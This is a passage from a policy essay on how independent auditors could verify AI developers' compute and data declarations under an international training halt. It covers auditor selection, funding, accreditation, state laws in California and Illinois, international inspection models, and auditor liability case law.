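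The Gujarat regulator also wanted honest readings, but under a halt, a national authority might share the developer's interest in hiding a violation and assign the firm that was easiest to control. An international body should therefore assign the auditor. Letting each state veto candidates would guard against a biased choice, but four vetoes could eliminate every firm.

**A levy** does not have to be large. The invented run uses 43.2 million chip-hours, so a charge of ten cents on each would raise $4.3 million, about the cost of a high-assurance audit. But it would give the developer another reason to under-declare. A charge on every registered chip would avoid this. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, half a cent per chip-hour of capacity would raise about the same amount each year, whether or not any exempted run took place. This steady income would let auditors keep their staff between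 runs.

The authority would have to set the auditor's fee as well as collect the money. A flat fee per audit worked in Gujarat, where each visit took about a day and involved standard measurements. In an audit of a training run, an auditor on a flat fee would get no extra pay for the time spent following up a suspicion. A fixed daily rate would suit such an audit better, with extra days allowed only if the authority approved them.

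**Payment by insurers** appeals to Brundage and colleagues because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer mainly cares about losses it would have to cover. If a developer exceeded its permitted compute by 50% and nothing went wrong, the insurer would pay nothing, although other states would regard the overrun as a serious violation. The insurer would also be competing for the developer's business and might lose it by insisting on an intrusive audit. Insurers could usefully add to the demand for audits, but they have the wrong interests to choose the only auditor.

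Two auditors would be harder to influence than one, particularly if the developer's rivals helped choose the second. If each had a 20% chance of missing a false declaration and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But they would examine the same records, so a good forgery could deceive both. A second auditor would also give more people access to the developer's secrets, and four firms might not have enough staff to do every audit twice.

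It would be cheaper for a second team to repeat part of the first auditor's work, as in Gujarat. If one plant in five there received a back-check, an audit team with 15 plants could expect about three a year. But if the authority back-checked one training run in five, an auditor with a single run would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the work on every run. Repeating 250 of the 1,250 steps that the auditor replayed in the invented run would cost about $17,000 in chip time, if the developer had kept the saved states. The comparison could also be more exact than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between the two visits. The second team could come from a government institute that doesn't compete for audits.

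Back-checks would also allow auditors to be paid for accuracy, although an auditor's errors may be too rare to measure on one run. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A permitting authority could plant false entries in a copy of the job log and base part of the auditor's pay on how many it found. The developer would have to help and keep the test secret from the auditor, so the test would detect carelessness more reliably than collusion.

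**Fixed terms** would work best if set per developer rather than per run. An auditor appointed for 90 days would spend much of that time learning how the cluster worked. With a single three-year term, it could use that knowledge on later runs, and it would have no renewal to lose by giving an adverse opinion. Gujarat's three-year limit was much weaker because a plant could dismiss its auditor after any year, and false reports were common despite the limit.

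One advantage of having few audit firms is that a developer that dismissed a strict auditor would have few others to try, each with a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. For training runs, the strongest combination is probably for an international authority to assign each auditor for one three-year term, a levy on chips to fund the audits, and a second team to repeat part of every audit.

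### Staff who change sides

None of these options would stop auditors from leaving to work for developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. According to Kahn, developers often lure away people with the right skills. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with developers for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research.

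Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move from an AI developer to an audit firm, or the reverse. For people joining an audit firm, a ban on all audit work would exclude many of the engineers who know how large clusters operate. A narrower rule could bar them from auditing their former employer for, say, two years but let them audit other developers.

But under the narrower rule, engineers who still owned shares in their former employer would have a reason to overlook its violations and to find fault with its competitors. They would need to sell the shares before auditing anyone in the industry, which may take time if the company is not listed on a stock exchange.

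The ban for people leaving should cover any developer they have recently audited. It should also cover job negotiations, because an auditor who has discussed a job with a developer is no longer independent. Few engineers would accept a year without work, so the levy might have to pay their salaries during the ban. If ten people left each year on salaries of $500,000, this would cost $5 million, more than the audit of the invented run. A six-month ban would halve the cost, but it would be easier for a developer to promise an auditor a job and wait for the ban to end.

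## Who accredits and supervises the auditor

An authority that assigns auditors needs a list of firms to choose from, and the other states in an agreement need a reason to trust that list. Most audit systems provide that reason through a standard, an accreditation body and a supervisor. The standard sets out what an audit firm must be able to do, and the accreditation body checks firms against it before they take on work. After the auditor has examined its clients, the supervisor opens some of the auditor's files to see whether the evidence supports the opinions. The supervisor mostly reads what the auditor wrote down, whereas in the Gujarat back-checks a second team repeated the measurements.

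The EU focuses mostly on accrediting emissions verifiers, while the United States relies more on inspecting company auditors after they sign their audit reports.

### How the EU accredits emissions verifiers

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is non-profit and may not compete with the firms it accredits. A firm that wants to verify emission reports applies for accreditation to cover particular kinds of site, such as oil refineries. The body's assessors check the firm against the EU's verification regulation and ISO 14065, an international standard for organisations that verify environmental statements. They read the firm's procedures, visit its office and watch its staff carry out a verification.

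A certificate lasts at most five years. The accreditation body checks the firm every year and can suspend it, withdraw its certificate or restrict it to fewer kinds of site. The body also exchanges information with the emissions authorities, which tell it when they find errors in a report the firm has verified, so a firm can lose its accreditation over a careless opinion.

The accreditation bodies evaluate one another through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation. Every member state must accept verifiers accredited by any body that has passed this evaluation, so a Polish firm can check a German power station.

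An accreditation body for training run auditors could test applicants by training a small model, writing a declaration with deliberate errors in it and seeing which applicants find them. It couldn't begin by watching applicants at work, because nobody has yet audited such a declaration. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost around $14,000 at two dollars per chip-hour. The test should also include a large job log with false entries, because such a small run would not show whether a firm could cope with the logs of 20,000 chips.

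### How the United States inspects company auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to supervise the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, most because they look risky and a few at random, then read the working papers and question the audit team.

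The inspectors put the most serious findings in Part I.A of their report. A Part I.A deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it, although the accounts may still be correct.

The PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The rates across all audits are probably lower, because inspectors seek out difficult ones. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards, long experience and annual inspections. If 20% of training run audits had a similar deficiency and an authority granted six exemptions a year, the chance that at least one of that year's opinions lacked sufficient evidence would be 74%.

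Inspections work only if the auditor doesn't know in advance which files the supervisor will open. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It used the lists to improve those files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. A supervisor of training run auditors could choose files by a public random draw after the auditor has sealed them, the same way training steps are chosen for replay.

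The PCAOB normally examines an audit after the firm has signed the opinion. This is acceptable for company accounts because a company can correct them later. But a developer can't undo a forbidden training run, so a supervisor should inspect some of the auditor's work during the run.

A supervisor can also lose its political support. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the board survived. The Commission, which appoints the board's members, has since appointed a new chair and cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%. Under a treaty, states would have little reason to rely on a supervisor that one country's legislature could close.

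### California's register and credential

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. It created a compulsory register for all auditors and a voluntary credential for those with proven expertise.

AB 1405 creates the register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The full text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI developer needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must describe its services, certifications and methods, but it doesn't have to pass an assessment. The agency publishes these details with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

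Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably impair their judgement, though an ordinary audit fee does not count as one.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they designed or operated for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
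- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is going on.

An earlier version of the bill would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the client. Without that waiting period, an engineer could sign the report and start negotiating a job with the developer days later.

Under AB 1405, the auditor must keep its report and supporting evidence for at least ten years. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, a requirement that would be useful in a training run audit. But the auditor gives the report to the client, not to the state, and the bill does not provide for routine inspection of audit files. The agency may investigate after somebody reports misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the register. The people who worked on a bad audit are the most likely to notice it, and the bill forbids audit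 firms from punishing staff who report one.

The agency makes it easier for licensed accountants by treating them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and reporting if they comply with their own profession's standards. It refers complaints about them to the state's accountancy board. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, but an accountancy board may find it hard to judge whether an audit team understood a job scheduler.

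The voluntary credential comes from SB 813, which allows the agency to designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications, measurements and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and are free of the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that consider matters such as conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Clients may pay IVOs at market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result.

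No developer has to hire an IVO. The incentive is mainly legal, because a court hearing a claim for harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave certified developers stronger protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom then brought the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. The order also calls for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have to admit IVOs to their premises for periodic audits.

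The recommendations appeared in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences for a lack of independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning IVOs to developers itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. IVOs would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These changes would fix the main weaknesses of AB 1405, but they are not binding until the legislature acts.

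### Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Unlike California, Illinois makes audits compulsory. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

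The auditor compares the developer's conduct with its own published safety framework. An emissions verifier also works from a plan that the operator wrote, but the authority approves that plan first. An Illinois developer with a vague framework could pass an audit more easily than one with a strict framework.

Virginia's legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition supports third-party audits and advised on the Illinois and California measures.

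U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In late November 2026, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote that no congressional proposal for mandatory audits had become law. The federal government has relied on voluntary measures such as the White House accord.

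Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This arrangement is closer to what a halt would need, because the experts would answer to the authority.

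Few of these rules would lead an auditor to check how much compute or data a run used.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Would an audit cover compute or data figures? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; voluntary | Not by default. The criteria concern models "in operation", not training |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Only where a state law requires controls over such figures |
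| California order N-9-26 and the recommendations | Order in force; recommendations not binding | In part. Developers would disclose the compute they use to automate AI development |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Only if the developer's framework contains commitments about them |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not as its main purpose, which is to evaluate models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No. Assessors examine safety controls |
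| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by the AI Act | No. Evaluators test the model, and the developer documents compute and data separately |

California could come closest by accident. A separate state law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the approximate number of items. An auditor hired to assess the controls behind that summary would have to look at how the developer counts its data. California's main frontier safety law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer near that threshold needs some way to count its operations. The invented run of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the threshold.

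### Standards for the auditors themselves

An accreditation body cannot assess applicants without a standard. Several exist for AI auditors, but none covers training run declarations.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. The requirements cover the auditors' knowledge and the time they spend on each client. A firm accredited under the standard could confirm that a developer has a procedure for recording compute, but its certification would not cover whether the record of a particular run was correct.

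ISO/IEC 17029 is a better starting point, although it does not mention AI. It covers any organisation that checks other people's claims, and ISO 14065 adapts it to environmental statements. It distinguishes validation, which means checking whether a claim about the future is plausible, from verification, which means checking whether a claim about the past is true. A training run declaration needs both, because the auditor would validate the developer's estimate before the run and verify the final figures afterwards. Someone would still have to write the requirements specific to training runs, including how to sample training steps and how many people an audit team needs.

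AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations that includes METR. It sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. An authority could copy some of these conditions into its permits, for example to stop a developer from dictating the findings. But AEF-1 is designed for tests of models, and a firm can meet every condition without knowing how to reconcile chip-hours.

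Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent review of each assessor's work. Her description of the gap is correct, although Schellman, as she discloses, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if accreditation became compulsory.

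### Finding enough qualified people

Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. A training run audit would need both, as well as cluster engineers.

Demand for these people will rise even without a halt. Illinois' first compulsory audits are due in 2028. When the law passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that this gave the field about a year and a half to build expertise. California's register and credential will open during the same period.

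Each layer of supervision also takes people away from the audits. If six exempted runs each needed a team of eight, the audits would require 48 people. Ten people with similar skills at both the accreditation body and the supervisor would bring the total to 68. The field has a few hundred people, but most of them test models and have never reconciled a cluster's records. People with that experience mainly work for AI developers and cloud providers.

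A supervisor could recruit from them if it could pay enough. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, so it does not have to follow civil-service pay scales. A new international supervisor could have the same freedom. It would also need to train accountants and data centre engineers in each other's work, because hiring from the existing pool would leave fewer people to do the audits.

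### When supervisors depend on the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a supervisor comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It could affect every layer of an audit system, starting with the standard. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise California on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers have knowledge the state needs, but they also have an interest in criteria that their employers can easily meet.

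The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, warns about capture and "regulatory moats", Broadband Breakfast reports. Regulatory moats are rules so expensive to follow that they protect established firms from new competitors. Costly accreditation could do this for audit firms. If only two could afford it, the permitting authority would hardly dare to suspend either. CDT also notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains notoriously difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even an independent supervisor may therefore struggle to tell a good assessment from a poor one. Compute figures are easier to check because a second team can repeat the calculation.

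Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

In a small field, people also move between the supervisors and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law with more than a dozen contributors, lists several who have changed jobs, including a writer now at Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI, and another writer now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out the law. Such moves are not improper, and the study argues for stronger outside assessment. But the body supervising auditors under a halt would recruit from the same small group of people, so it would need the same rules on shares and job offers as the auditors.

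Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. Even a flawless audit by an accredited auditor achieves little if nobody has to act on an adverse opinion. Under a halt, the permit would be such a tool, as long as the authority was willing to suspend it.

### Would one state trust another's auditor?

If the United States accredited a firm and that firm gave an unqualified opinion on an American developer's run, China would have to decide whether to rely on it. The United States would face the same problem if a firm accredited by China gave such an opinion on a Chinese developer's run.

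When the PCAOB finally gained full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022, it reviewed eight company audits by two firms and found Part I.A deficiencies in seven of them. Both firms had local licences and belonged to well-known global networks, but American regulators learned what was in the audit files only by inspecting them.

**Mutual recognition** would be the easiest solution to set up. Each state would accredit its own auditors, and the others would accept their opinions. Accreditation bodies from more than 100 economies, including the United States and China, already accept one another's work in fields such as laboratory testing. They rely on peer evaluation, in which assessors from several countries visit each accreditation body. No developer would have to show secrets to a foreigner, and the system could use existing institutions.

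Peer evaluation can reveal a careless accreditation body, but it is much less likely to reveal an otherwise competent one that ignores a particular run on its government's orders. The EU can accept this weakness because its members share laws, courts and a long habit of cooperation, and because one falsely verified power station does limited damage. Mutual recognition would therefore suit allied states, or small exempted runs, better than a large run in a rival country.

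**Joint teams** would consist of auditors accredited by different states, all of whom would have to sign the audit. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar since 1991. Each distrusted the other's nuclear programme, so they set up a common agency, ABACC, to have each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspectors have a national reason to be thorough, which accreditation rules cannot create.

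A joint team works as long as one member is honest, competent and able to see all the evidence, and the last condition is the hardest to meet. In 2004, Brazil kept international inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The inspectors eventually accepted a view of the surrounding pipes and equipment. A developer might similarly let a foreign auditor count chips and read power meters but not see the training code. The foreign auditor could then help to confirm the chip-hours, but would have to rely on a colleague's account of the replayed steps.

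Joint teams can also deadlock. A state might tell its auditor to withhold every signature to delay a rival's project. To discourage this, the rules could require any auditor who withholds a signature to name the specific record or step they object to, which a third party could then check within a few days.

**A public inspectorate** would take the decision away from private firms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Each organisation belongs jointly to its member states, so its inspectors have no clients to lose. They can also compare records from different sites.

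The OPCW also has long experience with commercial secrets. When a state demands a sudden inspection of a suspicious site, the treaty lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers if it tries to demonstrate compliance in some other way. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well this rule would work. It would also transfer badly to training runs, because the inspectors would need to examine the computers.

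Governments can also put pressure on an inspectorate. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends there. Inspectorates also take time to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, a delay far longer than a 90-day training run. Money should be less of a problem. A staff of 100 at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which the suggested audit charge of half a cent per chip-hour would raise from about 1.1 million chips.

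Under IAEA safeguards, each state must keep records of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors test them with independent measurements. A halt could divide the work in the same way. Private auditors would examine the code, data and logs, and the inspectorate would accredit them, watch some audits in progress and repeat a random part of each one. The inspectorate would then need perhaps 30 people at first instead of 100. Allied states could accept its accreditation without further checks, while rivals could insist on a joint team for any run above an agreed size. If the host government refused to admit the inspectors, the authority would have to suspend the permit, as it would for missing logs.

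## Liability for a wrong certificate

A supervisor can withdraw an auditor's accreditation for signing a clean opinion on a false declaration, but that does not compensate anyone harmed. Whether anyone can sue depends on who was harmed, who hired the auditor, and whether the auditor was careless or dishonest. Courts have mostly dealt with these questions in cases about investors and lenders who relied on company accounts. The victims of a false training run declaration would be other states and the public, and most of them would never have read the auditor's opinion.

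### Four kinds of liability

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run declared 20 trillion tokens but used 30 trillion, and the auditor still gave a clean opinion. The auditor could face four kinds of legal case.

| Liability | Who brings the case | What they have to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The client | The auditor did less than it had agreed to do | Damages, often limited by the contract |
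| Negligence | Someone outside the contract | The auditor owed them a duty of care, was careless and caused their loss | Damages |
| Regulatory | The supervisor or the permitting authority | The auditor broke the rules for audits | A fine or the loss of its licence |
| Criminal | A prosecutor | The auditor knew the opinion was false or, in some countries, didn't care whether it was true | A fine or prison |

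A contract claim would achieve little if the developer hired the auditor, because a developer that lied about its tokens would have a weak case against an auditor that believed it. If the permitting authority hired the auditor, the authority could bring the claim itself, which is another reason for it to appoint and pay auditors.

Regulatory penalties have the advantage of not requiring proof of loss. A supervisor could fine an auditor for replaying 100 training steps when the approved plan required 1,250, even if the declaration turned out to be true.

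Criminal law covers the worst cases. In the UK, an auditor who knowingly or recklessly puts a materially misleading statement in a company audit report commits an offence punishable by a fine. Prosecutors may find it hard to prove that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly, because an auditor can usually claim that the client deceived it too.

### How far negligence reaches

The classic American decision on careless auditors is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had audited a rubber importer and given it 32 numbered copies of the certificate to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the importer was insolvent. One of its employees had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger.

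A lender that had relied on the certificate sued the auditors, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for negligence. The New York Court of Appeals overturned the award because the lender was not the auditors' client. The court reasoned that a simple blunder could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The court nevertheless ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. An auditor commits fraud by certifying something as a known fact without knowing whether it is true, and gross carelessness can be evidence that the auditor never believed its own opinion. The auditors said they had sampled about 200 invoices. The court accepted that sampling was probably enough for sales recorded in the usual way, but not for an entry that nothing else in the books supported. An auditor who sampled only declared training runs and then certified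 that there were no others would be making a similar mistake.

Many American courts now follow a wider rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, an auditor who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a limited group of people who the auditor knows will receive it. They must have lost money by relying on it in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. The auditor doesn't need to know their names. If a client says it needs the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor may be liable to whichever bank lends the money.

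The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a case about Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983. The auditor had approved accounts showing a profit of $69,000 for 1982. The investors' expert identified more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and put the true result at a loss of over $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence, but the court reversed the award because only a client can bring that claim. The investors couldn't recover under Section 552 either, because the jury had rejected their separate claim of negligent misrepresentation.

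The court limited the auditor's liability partly because the client controls the accounts, so making the auditor pay for every loss would be out of proportion to its fault. The court also reasoned that investors can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own audit. States could do something similar by writing a right of inspection into the treaty, but members of the public have no such option.

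English law puts more emphasis on the purpose of the audit. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in another and then taken it over, relying on accounts that it said overstated the profits. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the auditors owed it no duty of care for those purchases. The law required the audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights at the general meeting, not so that anyone could decide whether to buy shares. For a training run, the wording of the permit or treaty would therefore matter. If the opinion's only stated purpose were to inform the permitting authority's decision, another state that relied on the opinion to hold back its own training might have no claim.

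### Regulators as recipients

The permitting authority would be in a stronger position than most third parties, as the California Court of Appeal's *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998) shows. California requires insurers to file an audit report with the state insurance commissioner. One insurer had counted as free assets $2 million of bank deposits that it had pledged as security for loans to related companies. Arthur Andersen asked the banks to confirm the deposits but did not send a separate letter asking about pledges. The commissioner's staff relied on the clean opinion and took no action. The next year, the staff sent the banks letters asking about pledges, and the banks disclosed them.

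The California Court of Appeal allowed the commissioner's claim to proceed, without deciding whether Andersen had been careless. Because the law required the insurer to file the report, its auditor had to expect the commissioner to rely on it. According to Maitland Chambers' *The Law Society v KPMG Peat Marwick & Ors* (2000), an English trial judge similarly held that accountants who report on solicitors' accounts owed a duty of care to the Law Society, then the solicitors' regulator, and the appeal court approved his approach.

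In an older New York case that may also be relevant, a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The court held the weighers liable to the buyer because the certified weight was wrong. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court distinguished this from an audit, because anyone can check a weight against a fixed standard while an audit opinion depends on judgement. An opinion on a declaration would involve both checkable facts and judgement. Counting chips or replaying a training step resembles weighing beans, while concluding that no run is missing requires judgement. Courts might therefore hold auditors to a stricter standard on accuracy than on completeness, although an undeclared run would do more damage to a halt than an error in a declared one.

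The table shows how courts would probably apply these rules if a careless audit caused only financial loss.

| Rule | The permitting authority | Other states | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* and later New York cases | Can sue if it hired the auditor or dealt with it directly | Can sue only if the auditor dealt with them directly | Cannot sue |
| Section 552 and *Bily* | Can sue as the intended recipient | May be able to sue if the treaty makes them recipients | Cannot sue |
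| *Caparo* | Can probably sue if the audit was for its decision | May be able to sue if the treaty names their use of the opinion | Cannot sue |

Even a state with a valid claim might recover very little. The authority could claim the cost of investigating the false declaration, but a state that had held back its own training for a year could hardly prove what the lost advantage was worth. It might also be unwilling to explain in court how it had discovered the violation.

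### When people are injured

Courts are more generous to people who suffer physical harm. A Massachusetts decision in *B. Economic Harm*, a set of legal teaching materials, applies ordinary negligence rules when a professional's mistake injures someone, but narrower ones when it only costs them money. Section 311 of the Restatement, quoted in the California case *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, covers careless false information that leads to physical harm, even if the person hurt is not the one who relied on it. In *Randi W.*, school districts had recommended a former employee without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. The court allowed a pupil at his next school, who said he had assaulted her, to sue the districts although she had never seen their letters.

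Someone injured by an unlawfully trained model could make the same argument, since the authority would have relied on the false opinion. But they would have to prove that a careful audit would have exposed the extra training, that the authority would have acted in time, and that the permitted model would not have caused the same injury. The last point might be impossible to prove for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of the permitted 20 trillion.

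The best-known test of a certifier's liability for physical harm concerns breast implants that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required an outside body to certify PIP's quality system, and PIP had appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP became insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains that she argued unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's business records could have exposed the fraud.

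The EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things. They did have to act on evidence that a product might break the rules, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports. The court also accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from the certifier, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017).

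The national courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had ignored warning signs. In 2020, the same court held in another patient's case that a certifier could in principle be liable, and returned the case to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018. The Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021, eleven years after French authorities had discovered the fraud, and disputes over compensation continued afterward. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it as well.

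The certifier's defence is weaker if its own staff had seen the danger. In January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate German firm, had certified the dam as stable the year before. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09. Experts advising the mine's owner, Vale, had recommended at least 1.3. One engineer had warned colleagues by email that Vale would press them to sign even if the dam failed the test.

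In 2020, prosecutors charged both companies and 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, which scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of victims are also suing the German parent company in Munich, and the company denies legal responsibility. No final judgment is known in either case.

Both disputes suggest that a treaty should state the auditor's duties explicitly. If the rules don't require surprise visits or checks of purchasing records, an auditor can comply and still miss the fraud. The EU has since required medical device certifiers to carry out unannounced audits. A treaty should also say who can claim damages and in which court, because it could otherwise take victims ten years to find out.

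### Does liability improve audits?

An auditor that faces no penalty for a wrong certificate may do less work to save money. Suppose skipping some checks saves it $1 million and raises the chance of missing a false declaration by two percentage points. If a court would hold the auditor responsible for half of these misses, skipping the checks raises its chance of paying damages by one percentage point. The damages would have to be $100 million for the expected cost to equal the saving. A firm with five clients paying $4 million each could not pay that from its own funds, so it might act as if its liability were much lower.

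If liability were unlimited, damages for a forbidden model could exceed the value of every audit firm, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. The California Supreme Court also observed that auditors who expect to be sued however carefully they work have little reason to improve. They may instead avoid risky clients, and an authority with only four qualified firms could lose one or two.

The *Bily* judges noted that nobody had given them data showing that wider liability improves audits, but they had no data to support their own doubts either. Later research is mixed. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors in states where outsiders could sue them more easily were more likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan,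 2001) found that after a 1995 federal law made it harder for investors to sue, auditors were less likely to have given such a warning before a company went bankrupt.

*The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) found no fall in audit quality when British firms adopted a legal form that protects partners' personal assets. The firms themselves could still be sued, so this is weak evidence about removing liability altogether. More frequent warnings are also an imperfect sign of quality, because an auditor who fears being sued may warn about healthy companies too. Liability probably has some effect on what auditors report, but nobody has measured its effect on their ability to catch a well-prepared fraud.

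### Ways to limit or secure liability

| Option | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Set the most an auditor can pay for carelessness | A low cap may cost less than doing the work |
| Proportionate liability | Make the auditor pay only for its share of the fault | Victims lose the rest if the developer is bankrupt |
| Bond | Have the auditor deposit money that it loses after a serious failure | Ties up the money of small firms |
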